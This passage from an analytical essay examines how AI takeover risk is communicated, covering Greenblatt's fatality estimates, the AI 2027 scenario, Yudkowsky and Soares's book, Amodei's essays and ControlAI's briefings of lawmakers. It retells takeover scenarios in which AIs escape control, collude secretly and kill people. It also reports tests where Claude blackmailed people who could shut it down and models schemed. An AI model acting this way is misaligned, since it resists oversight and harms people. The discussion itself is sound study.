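People could also die in the takeover itself, or because an AI wanted to kill them or change them beyond recognition. His estimates for the three causes are:

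| Cause | Deaths | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial growth | 25% chance that a high fraction die | 15% |
| An active wish to kill or alter people | 8% chance of many deaths | 4% |
| The takeover itself, if industrial growth does not cause extinction | About 25% of people on average | 5% |

The chances of extinction add up to 24 per cent, and he gives the total as about 25. In the other 75 per cent of cases he expects an average of about 35 per cent of people to die. The expected share of people killed is therefore

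$$0.25 + 0.75 \times 0.35 \approx 0.51$$

which he rounds to 50 per cent. This is an average over very different outcomes, some of which kill everyone and some almost nobody. It doesn't mean that he predicts half of humanity will die.

The estimate for the takeover itself is among the easiest to dispute. Greenblatt found it moderately persuasive that human coups usually kill only a small part of the population. A commenter replied that coup leaders want people to rule over, whereas an AI would have no use for subjects and every reason to remove intelligent opponents. Another commenter suggested that an AI with enough working robots might start a nuclear war. Greenblatt guessed that a large nuclear war would kill less than a quarter of humanity. He also expected a weaker AI to kill more people, because it would find it harder to win without doing so.

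Greenblatt changed some of his figures when other commenters pressed him. He raised the chance that industrial growth would kill more than half of humanity to perhaps 35 per cent. He put the chance that an AI would care enough to spend one ten-billionth of its resources on keeping people alive at about 35 per cent, so most of his hope rested on trade. Forecasts in the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?* had changed even more. One commenter first gave a 50 per cent chance that a takeover would kill more than 99 per cent of people, leaned towards a third on another day, and later suggested 20 per cent.

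One reader of Greenblatt's notes said they never knew how seriously to take such percentages, and wondered whether people knew enough to give a number. The percentages help show which assumptions matter and make it hard to claim near-certainty in either direction, but they don't establish that 25 per cent is a better estimate than 60.

### What the estimates change

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt himself wrote that people probably shouldn't act very differently if they came to expect a takeover to kill 25 per cent of people instead of 90, or put the chance of extinction at 10 per cent instead of 90. Humans would lose control of their future either way. Even someone who cared only about their own survival would find the risk intolerable. If the chance of takeover is 40 per cent, Greenblatt's figures give that person about a 20 per cent chance of dying, compared with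 40 per cent if a takeover kills everyone.

In the MIRI discussion, someone suggested that MIRI's conclusion held on expected value even if Greenblatt was right about the deaths. Someone replied that this was true for people who care mainly about the far future, but not clearly true for those who just want to survive. A person who hopes that advanced AI will cure ageing within their lifetime might accept a 20 per cent risk but refuse a 40 per cent one. Another participant cared much more about preventing a 10 per cent chance of extinction than about preventing two billion near-certain deaths, so whether anyone survives matters a great deal to that person.

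The estimates also affect some practical decisions. Greenblatt observed that failed takeover attempts could kill many people, for instance in a pandemic, and that some precautions could reduce these deaths even if they did not prevent an eventual takeover. A government that believed a takeover would kill everyone anyway would see less point in such precautions. On whether to halt superintelligent AI development, his estimates and MIRI's both point to grave danger.

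### The claim in a book title

Yudkowsky and Soares made the slogan the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The title combines two claims: that a superintelligence built with anything like today's understanding would take over, and that the takeover would kill everyone. Greenblatt disputes the second claim in his notes, which he described as relevant to the discussion of the book. He found it implausible that everyone would be overwhelmingly likely to die if misaligned AIs took over.

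Yudkowsky and Soares are slightly more guarded in the book's online supplement. In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, they write that superintelligent AI will "(with high probability) kill all of us and destroy the future" if the world continues on its present course. They do not discuss survivors or stored brain scans. They say that it matters both whether people alive today are killed and what happens in the far future, and that these concerns don't conflict because holding off from building superintelligence serves both. This partly answers the critic who suspected Soares of talking about death because it was persuasive.

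The supplement also includes a parable that Soares wrote in 2023. In it, an AI burns every human for fuel, then fills galaxies with puppet shows in which vaguely human-shaped figures perform strange dances. The AI learned the drives behind these shows during training. The parable illustrates why Soares was unimpressed by the idea that an AI might care slightly about something like humans. An AI could satisfy aims that trace back to us without keeping anyone alive.

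The person who selected Greenblatt's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* for LessWrong's featured posts disagreed with its conclusion, but thought it good to feature one that differed from that of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Another commenter, more pessimistic than Greenblatt, thought the number of survivors mattered to hardly any decision except judging whether the book's particular thesis was wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares gave critics a reason to argue about survivors by putting "everyone" in the title. On Greenblatt's figures, somebody survives in three out of four takeovers, so a critic could reject the title while still expecting a takeover to kill about four billion people.

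## Science-fiction elements in essays and scenarios for the public

The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book tells readers that everyone will die but not how. Hundreds of scientists and AI developers have signed warnings about extinction, and many people still respond, "But how?" *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) tries to answer them with stories in which AI leads to the death of all or almost all humans. Critch and Tsimerman hoped that telling such stories in public would build support for preventing these outcomes. But they noted that even if everyone privately thinks a scenario makes sense, it can "seem fantastical or aberrant to be the one to raise" it.

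Anyone who explains how AI could cause harm has to choose some machines, weapons and motives. If these do not exist yet, the explanation will sound like science fiction. A writer addressing the general public can't watch the audience's faces or take questions, and so has to choose in advance.

### How people die in *AI 2027*

In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario that follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, month by month as it uses its AI systems to speed up its own research. By September 2027 its newest system, Agent-4, is better at AI research than any human, but it does not have the aims its developers intended. Researchers find signs that it is working against them, and a committee of company and government representatives has to decide whether to keep using it.

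The scenario has two endings. In the hopeful one, the company slows down. In the "race" ending, the committee votes six to four to carry on. Agent-4 designs a successor that serves Agent-4 instead of the company, and the successor makes a secret deal with its Chinese rival. A joint system called Consensus-1 then takes over from both.

For a while people live well, with cures for most diseases and a luxurious basic income. In mid-2030 Consensus-1 decides that humans are in the way of its factories and releases biological weapons in major cities. Most people die within hours, and drones kill the survivors. Robots scan the victims' brains and store the copies "for future study or revival". By 2035 data centres and laboratories cover the Earth. Creatures bred from humans as corgis were bred from wolves sit all day in something like offices, looking at readouts and excitedly approving of everything.

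Eleven months earlier, Duleba had declined to bring up stored brain scans because audiences will tolerate only so many strange ideas. Kokotajlo, who took part in that discussion, mentioned the scans briefly to a much larger audience. In his version no aliens buy them, since the scenario puts the nearest aliens more than fifty million light years away.

Kokotajlo and colleagues explain that the corgi-like creatures, which look like a joke, satisfy some of the drives that Agent-4 picked up in training. An AI that learned to produce results people approve of might end up wanting the approval itself and having no further use for the people. Soares's parable about puppet shows illustrates the same possibility.

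### Why the scenario is so specific

Kokotajlo and colleagues thought claims about the future were often frustratingly vague, so they tried to be as concrete and quantitative as they could. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out a crisis, and comments from more than 100 readers. They wrote the story one period at a time until they reached an ending, then discarded it and started again. Scott Alexander, who had criticised Greene's warning about simulations, rewrote the text to make it more engaging.

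They gave two main reasons for the detail. Describing the whole course of events made them notice questions and connections they had missed. They thought much of the project's value would have been lost if they had just said that a superintelligence would find some way to win. Specific predictions also let people check years later who was right. They invited critics to write rival scenarios and planned to award thousands of dollars in prizes for the best.

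Some people think a superintelligence could talk anyone into anything. Kokotajlo and colleagues left this strange idea out of their story because they were not sure of it and knew that it makes readers sceptical. The AI in their story only lobbies, trades favours and gives very good advice. A note beside the story explains the omission and adds that the story probably understates how persuasive such an AI would be. Readers therefore learn about the possibility, but someone who finds it absurd has no reason to reject the rest of the story.

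### How readers took it

Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI scientists, recommended the scenario. He said that nobody has a crystal ball, but that this kind of writing can help people notice important questions. A video about it, transcribed on Coconote, includes a clip of JD Vance, the US vice-president, saying that he is worried and has "actually read the paper". A scenario that includes brain scans can evidently reach a senior politician, although the clip does not show what Vance thought of the ending.

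The video's presenter and a newspaper columnist both presented one of the scenario's two endings as a forecast. The presenter told viewers that the scenario predicts human extinction unless we make different choices. The columnist, at Cityview (2025), a local paper in Des Moines, wrote that AI will soon outthink us, "then kill us, the report predicts".

Kokotajlo and colleagues were partly responsible for this. They warned that the scenario was one of many possible futures, and that from 2027 onwards things might plausibly move up to five times faster or slower. But they also called the scenario their best guess and said they were aiming for predictive accuracy. They wrote the race ending first, based on what seemed most plausible to them, and added the hopeful one afterwards.

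The year in the title caused a further misunderstanding, because a title has no room to distinguish the most likely year from the median estimate. In November 2025, AI 2027 added a note explaining that 2027 had been its single most likely year for human-level AI at publication, and that its median estimates were somewhat later. Both can be true, since someone might give 2027 a 15 per cent chance, more than any other year, and still think it more likely than not that such AI will arrive after 2030.

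### What detail does to probability

Every detail added to a story makes it easier to imagine and less likely to be true. Suppose a story depends on five independent details, each with an 80 per cent chance of being right. The chance that all five are right is

$$0.8^5 \approx 0.33$$

or 33 per cent. With ten such details it falls to 11 per cent. A reader who finds every step believable may still come away thinking that the whole story is likely.

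Even professionals make this mistake. In the early 1980s the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and relations would then break down. The second group gave higher estimates, but a break following an invasion cannot be more likely than a break for any reason. The invasion supplied a reason for the break and made it easier to picture.

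The 33 per cent figure assumes that the details are independent, and in a well-built story they are not. If the first detail has an 80 per cent chance, and each later one has a 95 per cent chance given those before it, the whole story has a chance of

$$0.8 \times 0.95^4 \approx 0.65$$

or 65 per cent. Some steps in *AI 2027* support each other in this way. Once an AI runs most of the factories and both armies, it needs little more luck to get rid of people.

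The ending of a story can also be more likely than the story itself, because other events could lead to the same ending. If one story of extinction has a 33 per cent chance of happening, and all the other ways extinction could happen have a combined chance of 30 per cent, the chance of extinction is 63 per cent. Disproving a detail therefore shows that this story will not happen as told, but may do little to show that people will survive.

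Vitalik Buterin (2025), co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, raised an objection of this kind to the biological attack in the race ending. In *My response to AI 2027*, he argued that if AI could cover forests and fields with factories by 2030, as it does in the story, the world's second-strongest AI could surely fit our buildings with sensors, lamps and air filters by then. He also described what he called "full science fiction", including microscopic filters inside the body and a system that adjusts people's immune systems as soon as a new pathogen appears. Buterin could make this argument because the scenario specifies a weapon and a date. But his defence needs a powerful AI on humanity's side, and in the story the two strongest have already joined forces against us. Even if he is right about the weapon, an AI with that much control could try something else.

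The corgi-like creatures don't affect whether anyone dies in the story. They make the story as a whole less probable, and a hostile reviewer can quote them to make the rest look silly. But without the biological weapons or something like them, readers would not see how people could die. A writer could tell readers which details the conclusion depends on and which are there for illustration.

Critch and Tsimerman avoid some of these problems by sorting their stories according to who, if anyone, intended to kill. The five categories are unintended deaths and deaths intended by a state, an institution such as a company, an individual or small group, or an AI. Every event that kills nearly everyone fits at least one of these categories. The stories are only examples, so adding detail to them doesn't make the categories less likely.

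The examples are still strange. In the unintentional case, robots win legal rights, take over the economy and outvote humans, who starve when solar panels replace farms. In another, states program drone fleets to retaliate automatically whenever someone crosses a red line, and small clashes grow into a world war. In a war between robotics companies and their own governments, one company releases a pathogen and keeps the vaccine for its staff. In the story about individuals, people compete to commit the worst atrocities in simulated worlds, and some begin to want to commit them in the real world.

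The taxonomy is useful because a reader who finds one story ridiculous has four others to consider. But a complete list of categories doesn't show how likely any of them is, so a sceptic can accept all of it and still expect nothing to go wrong. Critch and Tsimerman also list what they left out, including all solutions, which they omitted because any solution raises the political question of who should have the power to prevent a catastrophe.

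### From molecular machines to a virus

Yudkowsky's best-known account of how an AI could kill everyone involves molecular machines. In June 2022, in a long list of reasons to expect disaster, he described an AI that gets an unwitting person to mix proteins it has designed. These form a microscopic factory, which builds artificial bacteria as tough as diamond. The bacteria spread through the atmosphere, enter everyone's bloodstream and kill everyone at the same moment. He chose this example because there was already detailed analysis of what such machines could do at a minimum, and he thought that was enough, though a superintelligence would presumably find a better method.

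The example sounded like a film plot to readers who had not studied that analysis. It also let critics argue about chemistry when Yudkowsky's point was about intelligence. He thought a mind much more capable than ours would find a way to get rid of us if it wanted to, and he gave the example to show that at least one way exists.

The same month, Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, published an essay arguing that AI could defeat humanity without exotic technology or superintelligence. He estimated that whoever trained the first AI with human-level skills could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. If the copies were hostile, they would be a serious threat even if none was cleverer than a person, because they could earn money, recruit human allies and build up a base that people could not easily shut down. Readers of the essay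 have to accept one strange thing, a vast number of digital workers, but the rest is familiar from human conflicts.

The takeover story in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is closer to Karnofsky's than to Yudkowsky's earlier one. An AI called Sable escapes its developer's control, makes money online, and gets people to work for it, many of whom don't know what they are working for. Its main weapon is an engineered virus that leaves people with cancer, so that they depend on AI for treatments. Far more advanced technology appears only near the end, when Sable has become much more intelligent.

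Yudkowsky and Soares do not claim that events will go this way. They think humanity would be like a novice playing the best chess program, sure to lose but unable to predict a single move. They expect a superintelligence to use methods we cannot now describe, and compare us to Aztecs who saw Spanish ships arriving and had no idea what a gun was. So the story they told the public, including the virus that some readers may find far-fetched, is tamer than what they expect, and they said so.

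Mechanize's *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* criticises the book for relying on fiction. Mechanize is a start-up that wants AI to automate as much work as possible, so it has a stake in the argument. It complains that one of the book's three parts consists entirely of the Sable story, that nearly every other chapter contains an allegory, and that the book offers no testable theory. The Sable story shows at most that a takeover is conceivable, but a gripped reader may well mistake it for evidence. The complaint about testing applies less to *AI 2027*, which predicts dates and quantities that people can check.

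### Amodei's rule

Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models. His October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* described what powerful AI might do for the world if all went well. He began by explaining why he had seldom discussed these benefits. One reason was to avoid "sci-fi" baggage. He wrote that the few people who discuss radical AI futures often do so in a tone that evokes uploaded minds, space exploration and cyberpunk, and that this leads others to take their claims less seriously.

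Amodei objected that the tone carries unstated assumptions about what sort of future is desirable and how society would deal with its problems, so that the result reads like a fantasy for a narrow subculture and puts most people off. He did not say that these technologies were impossible or even unlikely. His objection is also separate from the one about credibility. Someone who wants AI to cure cancer may not want to live as software, and presenting the two together gives that person a reason to reject both. He avoids the term AGI (artificial general intelligence) partly because it has gathered similar baggage, and writes "powerful AI" instead.

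He still made large claims under this rule, suggesting that AI might defeat most diseases and lift billions of people out of poverty within five to ten years of becoming powerful enough. Like Kokotajlo and colleagues, he gave plenty of detail because he thought a concrete vision helped discussion more than a hedged and abstract one. He expected some readers to find his vision tame, and replied in a footnote that tame is good because people can handle only so much change at once.

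Amodei also broke the rule. Near the end he discusses an Iain M. Banks novel about an advanced galactic civilisation, and he admits in another footnote that he found it hard not to. He thinks people have few places besides science fiction to find ambitious thought experiments about what is to come, and he regrets that the genre has become so entangled with one subculture.

### Strange dangers in a sober essay

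In January 2026, Amodei turned to the dangers of AI in *The Adolescence of Technology*. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended the essay more for its remedies than for its warnings. Amodei's first piece of advice was to avoid "doomerism", by which he meant both the belief that doom is inevitable and a quasi-religious way of thinking about AI risk.

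He believes that doomerism did practical harm. In 2023 and 2024, he wrote, some of the least sensible voices became the most prominent, often through sensationalist social media accounts. They used language reminiscent of religion or science fiction and demanded extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. The issue became polarised, and by 2025 politicians were focused on AI's opportunities and neglected its risks, even though the danger was closer than before. He considered optimists' prophecies of salvation just as unhelpful.

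Amodei gave no evidence that the language caused the backlash. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, blames the backlash mainly on a campaign by people with money and power at stake. He adds that the public tends to assume a warning was overblown when disaster has not struck yet. He accepts that people worried about AI made mistakes too, such as the open letter calling for a pause in AI development. These explanations can all be partly true, and neither man tries to estimate how much each contributed.

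Amodei then describes strange dangers himself. An AI trained on stories about robot rebellions might come to expect that it will rebel. An AI might also decide that humans deserve extermination because they eat animals, or conclude that it is playing a video game in which the goal is to defeat all the other players. Later he wonders whether AI systems could invent a religion and convert millions of people, and calls the risks of digital human minds disquieting.

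Unlike *AI 2027*, he gives each possibility only a sentence or two, with no characters or scenery to create what Bostrom called an evocation hazard. He then concedes that it may all sound far-fetched and describes behavior that Anthropic has seen in tests. Claude sometimes blackmailed fictional employees who could shut it down. In another experiment, after cheating on tasks when told not to, Claude concluded that it was a bad person and began to behave destructively in other ways. Blackmail in a test is much less extreme than exterminating humanity, but it is some evidence that AI systems can develop odd and harmful motives. Nobody can offer similar evidence about what an AI would do with brain scans in 2035.

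Amodei also declined to choose one route to disaster, writing that "we don't need a specific narrow story for how it happens". He argued that an AI that is intelligent, able to act, consistent in its aims and hard to control is dangerous however it goes wrong. This argument doesn't depend on a chain of events whose probabilities must be multiplied. But he said more about why an AI might turn on people than about what it would then do to them, which leaves much of "But how?" unanswered.

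### Whether he misstated his opponents

Amodei did not say who the doomers were. Bensinger took him to mean Yudkowsky and Soares, and accused him of opening the essay with "strawmen" of their position. Bensinger added that without names, readers could not check Amodei's claims against what his opponents had written. Two of Amodei's descriptions are in dispute.

Amodei's "The Adolescence of Technology" first describes doomers as thinking that doom is inevitable. MIRI's leaders expect doom only if someone builds a superintelligence, and they campaign for a halt, which would be pointless if they thought nothing could help. Amodei later gives a more precise version, that training will inevitably lead powerful AI systems to seek power, which is closer to MIRI's view but not quite the same. Shapira's podcast episode with Harlan Stewart of MIRI, *What Dario Amodei Misses In "The Adolescence of Technology"*,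 has a segment on what it calls the "inevitability" strawman.

The other description concerns what an AI would want. Amodei wrote that the pessimists' argument assumes an AI "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal", but that researchers find real models to be psychologically complex. In an answer reprinted by Mowshowitz, Yudkowsky says he often described an AI that wants only paperclips because it is easier to explain, but that the number of goals makes no difference. An AI that also values staples and giant clocks would need metal and energy to make all of them, so it would have the same reason to take ours.

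Bensinger is right about this, because an AI can have a hundred goals and still have no use for people. The risk depends on whether any of those goals includes keeping people alive and in charge. Amodei offers relevant evidence when he reports that models pick up a wide range of humanlike motivations from the human writing they learn from. He also argues that people have a poor record of predicting from theory how AI systems will behave. Both points are serious replies to MIRI, and neither depends on the claim about a single goal.

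Bensinger apologised in the same series of comments for one of his own posts, about Amodei and people close to Open Philanthropy. He had mixed sarcastic criticisms into what looked like a summary of their views, which he called "needlessly confusing and sloppy". But he had named the people he was criticising, so they and their friends could object.

The labels may also affect how the public hears other people. Amodei avoided strange language himself, but he also associated unnamed critics with religion and science fiction. This made it riskier for them to speak plainly, which adds to what Bostrom called a signaling hazard. Stewart, whom Mowshowitz quotes, says the AI industry routinely paints its critics as "crazy weirdos" without saying which critics it means. Some readers repeated Amodei's framing. UIC Law Library's *Navigating the Anthropic CEO’s Technological Adolescence* presents him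 as "the adult in the room", between quasi-religious prophets of doom and reckless enthusiasts. Mowshowitz found a summary with three million views that also presented him as the reasonable man between two extremes.

Mowshowitz thinks a claim about powerful AI shouldn't be dismissed for sounding like science fiction, because any accurate account of such a future will sound that way. He points out that Amodei's own essay opens with a scene about meeting aliens, from the film *Contact*. He would have preferred "AI takeover" or "everyone dies" to the essay's term "autonomy risks". Greenblatt, quoted by Bensinger, similarly worried that people skimming the essay might not realise that Amodei sees a substantial possibility of most humans being killed. The section on autonomy risks mentions the extermination of humanity several times, but few people read 20,000 words closely, and skimmers often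 take in only the headings.

### Amodei's commercial interest

Anthropic makes its money from the technology Amodei warns about. Quartz described his warning as "delivered from a podium built out of venture capital". If governments accepted MIRI's message and imposed a halt, Anthropic would have to stop developing its most advanced models. Under the laws Amodei favoured as a first step, it would mainly have to publish more about its models and their risks. In the January essay he called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing the technology "fundamentally untenable". Readers therefore have good reason to compare his account of the people who want a halt with what those people have written.

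Amodei's commercial interest does not explain everything he does. He first stated his rule against science-fiction baggage in an essay about the benefits of AI, where a chief executive would normally gain from making the future sound spectacular. He wrote there that he worried about sounding like a propagandist, and that spending too much time promoting what one sells is bad for the soul. In *The Adolescence of Technology* he wrote that there is so much money in AI that even simple safety measures are hard to pass, and that some companies have been disturbingly negligent. He also supported laws in California and New York that require large AI developers, including his own, to disclose more about their safety practices.

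## What lawmakers are told in briefings

Amodei took 20,000 words to explain himself. Someone who briefs a lawmaker may get only 45 minutes, but can watch the lawmaker's reactions and answer questions. García Martínez describes such meetings in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. She was a policy adviser at ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence, so the group is describing its own work.

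Between late 2024 and mid-May 2025 she briefed more than 70 members of the UK's legislatures. Roughly a third were MPs, a third sat in the House of Lords, and a third came from Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. More agreed to meet after an unsolicited approach than she had expected. At least four in five knew AI mainly from occasional use of tools such as ChatGPT, and few had staff with time to study it.

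### How ControlAI presents extinction

If an adviser just says that AI could cause human extinction, the lawmaker will ask how, and García Martínez thought she lacked the standing to answer convincingly. So she began with a 2023 statement in which Nobel laureates, AI scientists and heads of AI companies said that reducing this risk should be a global priority. She showed lawmakers the signatories and pointed out the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. When some lawmakers were surprised or uncomfortable, she told them that she had felt the same and had asked herself what was driving the concern.

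She was relying on credit, in Hollander's sense, that the signatories had earned. A Nobel prize evidently gives its winner credit well outside their own field.

She then explained that AI is "grown, not built". Engineers write ordinary software line by line, whereas an AI system learns from data and its developers understand little of what goes on inside it. She cited Amodei's remark that people understand perhaps 3 per cent of how these systems work. As evidence that AI might escape human control, she cited experiments in which Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems, found models scheming. She also quoted the government's technology secretary, who had said that losing control of advanced AI would be catastrophic. She argued for regulation by pointing out that engineers have to show a bridge will hold before anyone drives over it.

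The objections she reports were mostly mundane. Some lawmakers suspected that technology bosses were talking up the danger to attract investment. One was confident that a company's board would stop any system that posed an unacceptable risk. Others thought governments that had failed to clean up social media had no hope of managing AI. A staffer said ChatGPT was only good for chicken recipes, "and not even very good ones". She doesn't report anyone saying that extinction sounds mad, but she notes that politicians are usually too polite to call a briefing stupid.

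For that reason she judged the meetings by what people did afterwards. A third of the lawmakers publicly supported ControlAI's campaign, acknowledging the concern about extinction and calling for targeted regulation of the most advanced AI. People had initially told ControlAI that lawmakers would never support such a strong statement.

This is good evidence that using the word "extinction" need not end the conversation, but weaker evidence that blunt language persuades people. The lawmakers had already agreed to a meeting, García Martínez reports no comparison with a group that heard a milder message, and a politician can acknowledge a concern without sharing it.

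### What the briefings left out

García Martínez's account includes nothing about simulated worlds, stored brain scans, trade with aliens or astronomical suffering, or even a story about how an AI would kill people. She warns that talk of an AI escaping containment can seem abrupt to a listener who does not yet know how AI systems work. She quotes Yudkowsky, who wrote that people explaining something tend to go back one step when they need to go back two or more.

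She also wanted lawmakers to be able to repeat the argument. An MP who supports the campaign will have to defend it to constituents and colleagues, and one who has forgotten the details will avoid the subject. The usual worry about weirdness points concerns the speaker's reputation, but the MP's reputation is at risk too. If an adviser persuades an MP that an AI might keep scans of our brains, the MP will have to say so on local radio.

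García Martínez tells other advocates that lawmakers deserve the truth, and that anyone who believes humanity faces extinction should not hide that belief. Her advice covers this main belief and does not ask speakers to list everything they think possible. ControlAI's wording also avoids the dispute over MIRI's slogan, since Greenblatt could agree that AI poses an extinction risk without accepting that everyone would die.

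### What ControlAI did next

More than 100 parliamentarians had supported ControlAI's campaign by February 2026, according to the group's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (2026) reports that the group had briefed 279 lawmakers and more than 90 US congressional offices by March. It also credits the group with prompting two debates in the House of Lords and a series of hearings in the Canadian Parliament.

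As lawmakers learned about the subject, ControlAI began asking them to support a ban on superintelligence. This resembles Wildeford's advice to start with a small request. In September 2026 the MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill, drafted by ControlAI, that would ban superintelligence in the UK. According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), the bill defines a superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage national security because it is able to displace, circumvent or otherwise defeat the human authorities. The definition doesn't mention extinction or what the AI might want, so a lawmaker could vote for the ban without having a view on whether a takeover would leave survivors.

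The analysis *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares the group's recruitment of parliamentarians with that of eight other British campaigns, including several on climate change. It concludes that more funding for ControlAI would probably be among the most cost-effective ways to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. But recruitment figures don't measure how well the parliamentarians understood the danger, and they can't establish whether a ban will pass. Private members' bills like Sobel's seldom become law without the government's support.

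### Soares's case for courage

García Martínez relied on famous names because she doubted her own authority. Nate Soares of MIRI thinks many advocates have a different problem: they sound ashamed of what they believe. *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (Soares, 2025) argues that people are very good at picking up social cues. Listeners will treat the idea that AI will kill us all as shameful if you do, and are more likely to take it seriously if you talk about it as an obvious and serious threat.

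He describes a dinner with an elected official where he encouraged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest concern they raised was that future AI might help Iran produce nuclear material. The official reported having much bigger worries, including superintelligence "wiping us completely off the map", perhaps starting in as little as three years.

Soares asks people to speak plainly without being rude. He thinks it is fine to tell a senator that the two of you can disagree and still work together. In the comments, he said that people should feel able to say "On my model, this is your most likely cause of death" if they believe it. He also said that someone who mainly fears superintelligence should not retreat to saying that it would be bad if terrorists used AI to make biological weapons.

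He cited the reception of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* as evidence that plain speaking works. He and Yudkowsky approached about seven national security professionals for endorsements. Five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. However, most elected officials declined to comment, and none of the members of Congress who praised it privately would do so in public. A LessWrong reader who liked the essay found the endorsements only moderately convincing, because authors try to get strong quotations rather than a representative sample. The endorsers had also seen the whole book, which a minister with half an hour to spare will not have.

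Soares's other example is SB 1047, a California bill that would have required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised its drafters to say much more about extinction. After the legislature weakened the bill and the governor vetoed it, one of the drafters concluded that it had been slightly too controversial, while Soares concluded that it had not been frank enough. He thought politicians saw it as an attempt to regulate an ordinary industry, because nobody who expected everyone to die would ask for annual reports. He conceded that he and the drafter had each taken the events as support for what they already believed.

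A commenter doubted that anyone would have switched to supporting a stronger bill, and thought it would have been easier to attack. Soares answered that he remembered telling the drafters his version was less likely to pass but would do more good for the public conversation. He admitted that hindsight could have distorted this memory.

### Why people in policy hold back

Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, agreed that speakers should not seem ashamed, but thought it was usually a mistake to treat a belief as obvious when the audience finds it far from obvious. Listeners may wonder whether the speaker thinks they are idiots, and may not feel free to object. He tries to signal which of his claims are easier to accept, treating "AI is a huge deal" as a simpler claim than "the AI might want to take our stuff".

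Soares replied that he did not want anyone to condescend. He was worried about people who get lost in side issues, such as whether AI might go fine "because we're all in a simulation anyway" or whether the chance that AI kills us is 25 or 90 per cent. He thought that people immersed in such disputes answer an official's question by expressing uncertainty, and forget to say that companies are trying to build superintelligence with very little idea of what they are doing. His advice to be courageous therefore applies to the central claim and does not support raising stranger ones, and he would apparently prefer to keep the simulation argument out of the meeting.

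Shlegeris was sceptical that these disputes had much effect on how people talk to officials. Other commenters suggested that people sound unsure because they fear their real position is unpalatable, or because they really are unsure. One commenter who took the 25 per cent view said they could not simply tell officials that AI should stop, because an attempt to stop it could easily make matters worse. The commenter compared this to Iranian leftists who had confidently argued that the Shah's regime must end, when so much depended on how it ended.

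Some organisations avoid naming specific risks because of how they expect officials to react. The head of CeSIA, a French think tank, gives an example in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026). About ten organisations, most of which had signed a public call for limits on dangerous AI, wrote to an international consultation without naming any specific risk. They hoped the letter would help them gain access to officials, and feared that officials who disagreed about one risk would ignore everything else. CeSIA hesitated for two weeks before declining to sign. It had also removed the page about risks from its own website to look more institutional, which its head now considers a mistake.

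These organisations made a prediction about how officials would react, so changing their minds would require evidence about officials rather than appeals to be braver. ControlAI's results give some reason to think the prediction was wrong.

CeSIA's head also searched 1,534 written submissions to a United Nations dialogue on AI. The word "cyber" appeared in 518 of them, "superintelligence" in 15 and "takeover" in one. A word count misses submissions that describe the danger in other words, and many of the organisations probably don't believe the danger is real. Even so, an official who read all the submissions would have learned very little about why some researchers expect AI to kill people.

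One commenter on Soares's essay imagined a scale of how openly speakers describe futuristic risks. At the top, a speaker tells lawmakers that nanobots may turn all matter into paperclips. At the bottom, a speaker compares AI to untested vaccines but gives no example of what could go wrong, for fear of sounding like science fiction. The commenter thought the best level was in between and that most people were far below it. García Martínez would be somewhere in the middle, because she speaks of extinction but illustrates the dangers with laboratory experiments and bridges.

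### Clark on the official's side of the table

In *Import AI 410*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2025) describes the same meetings from the listener's point of view. He calls much AI policy work "eschatological", meaning that it concerns the end of the world, and thinks the people who do it often don't realise how crazy they sound.

He asks readers to imagine a senior policymaker who starts the day worrying about a land war in Europe, rising prices, a possible conflict with China and planned terrorist attacks. Then an earnest young person with a PhD arrives and says "something akin to god" is coming in two years and everyone will die unless the policymaker acts now. The policymaker asks other experts. Some say AI is mostly hype, others say it matters enormously and the government should leave it alone, and still others say it will probably kill everyone. Each group thinks the others have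 started from the wrong assumptions.

Every policy option has drawbacks. Restricting exports of computer chips angers a large industry. A new institute takes staff and money from other causes. When the government negotiates voluntary commitments with companies, they can send many more people and know more about the technology. Passing a law uses up political favours and gives opponents something to attack for years.

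Policymakers who act on a briefing about AI risk get hardly any feedback, whereas someone who improves a hospital can at least count the patients. If the measures work, they prevent a disaster that most people never knew about and most of the others never expected. When policymakers go back to the person who briefed them, they hear that these steps were the minimum and have gained a little time.

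Clark's account suggests that advocates need more than courage to persuade officials. A confident speaker may convince an official of their sincerity, but the official will also have met equally confident people who believe the opposite. The account also shows why adding another strange claim could do harm even if the official believes it. An official who already cannot judge whether a policy reduced the risk of takeover will find it even harder to judge whether it improved humanity's position in some future trade with aliens. Clark was not, however, excusing officials or telling advocates to keep quiet.

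Amodei has since offered a simpler explanation for officials' reluctance. Because AI's radical effects had not yet arrived a few years ago, most officials saw it as the latest consumer app, and even those who wanted to act found it hard to design good policies.

### Documents written for governments

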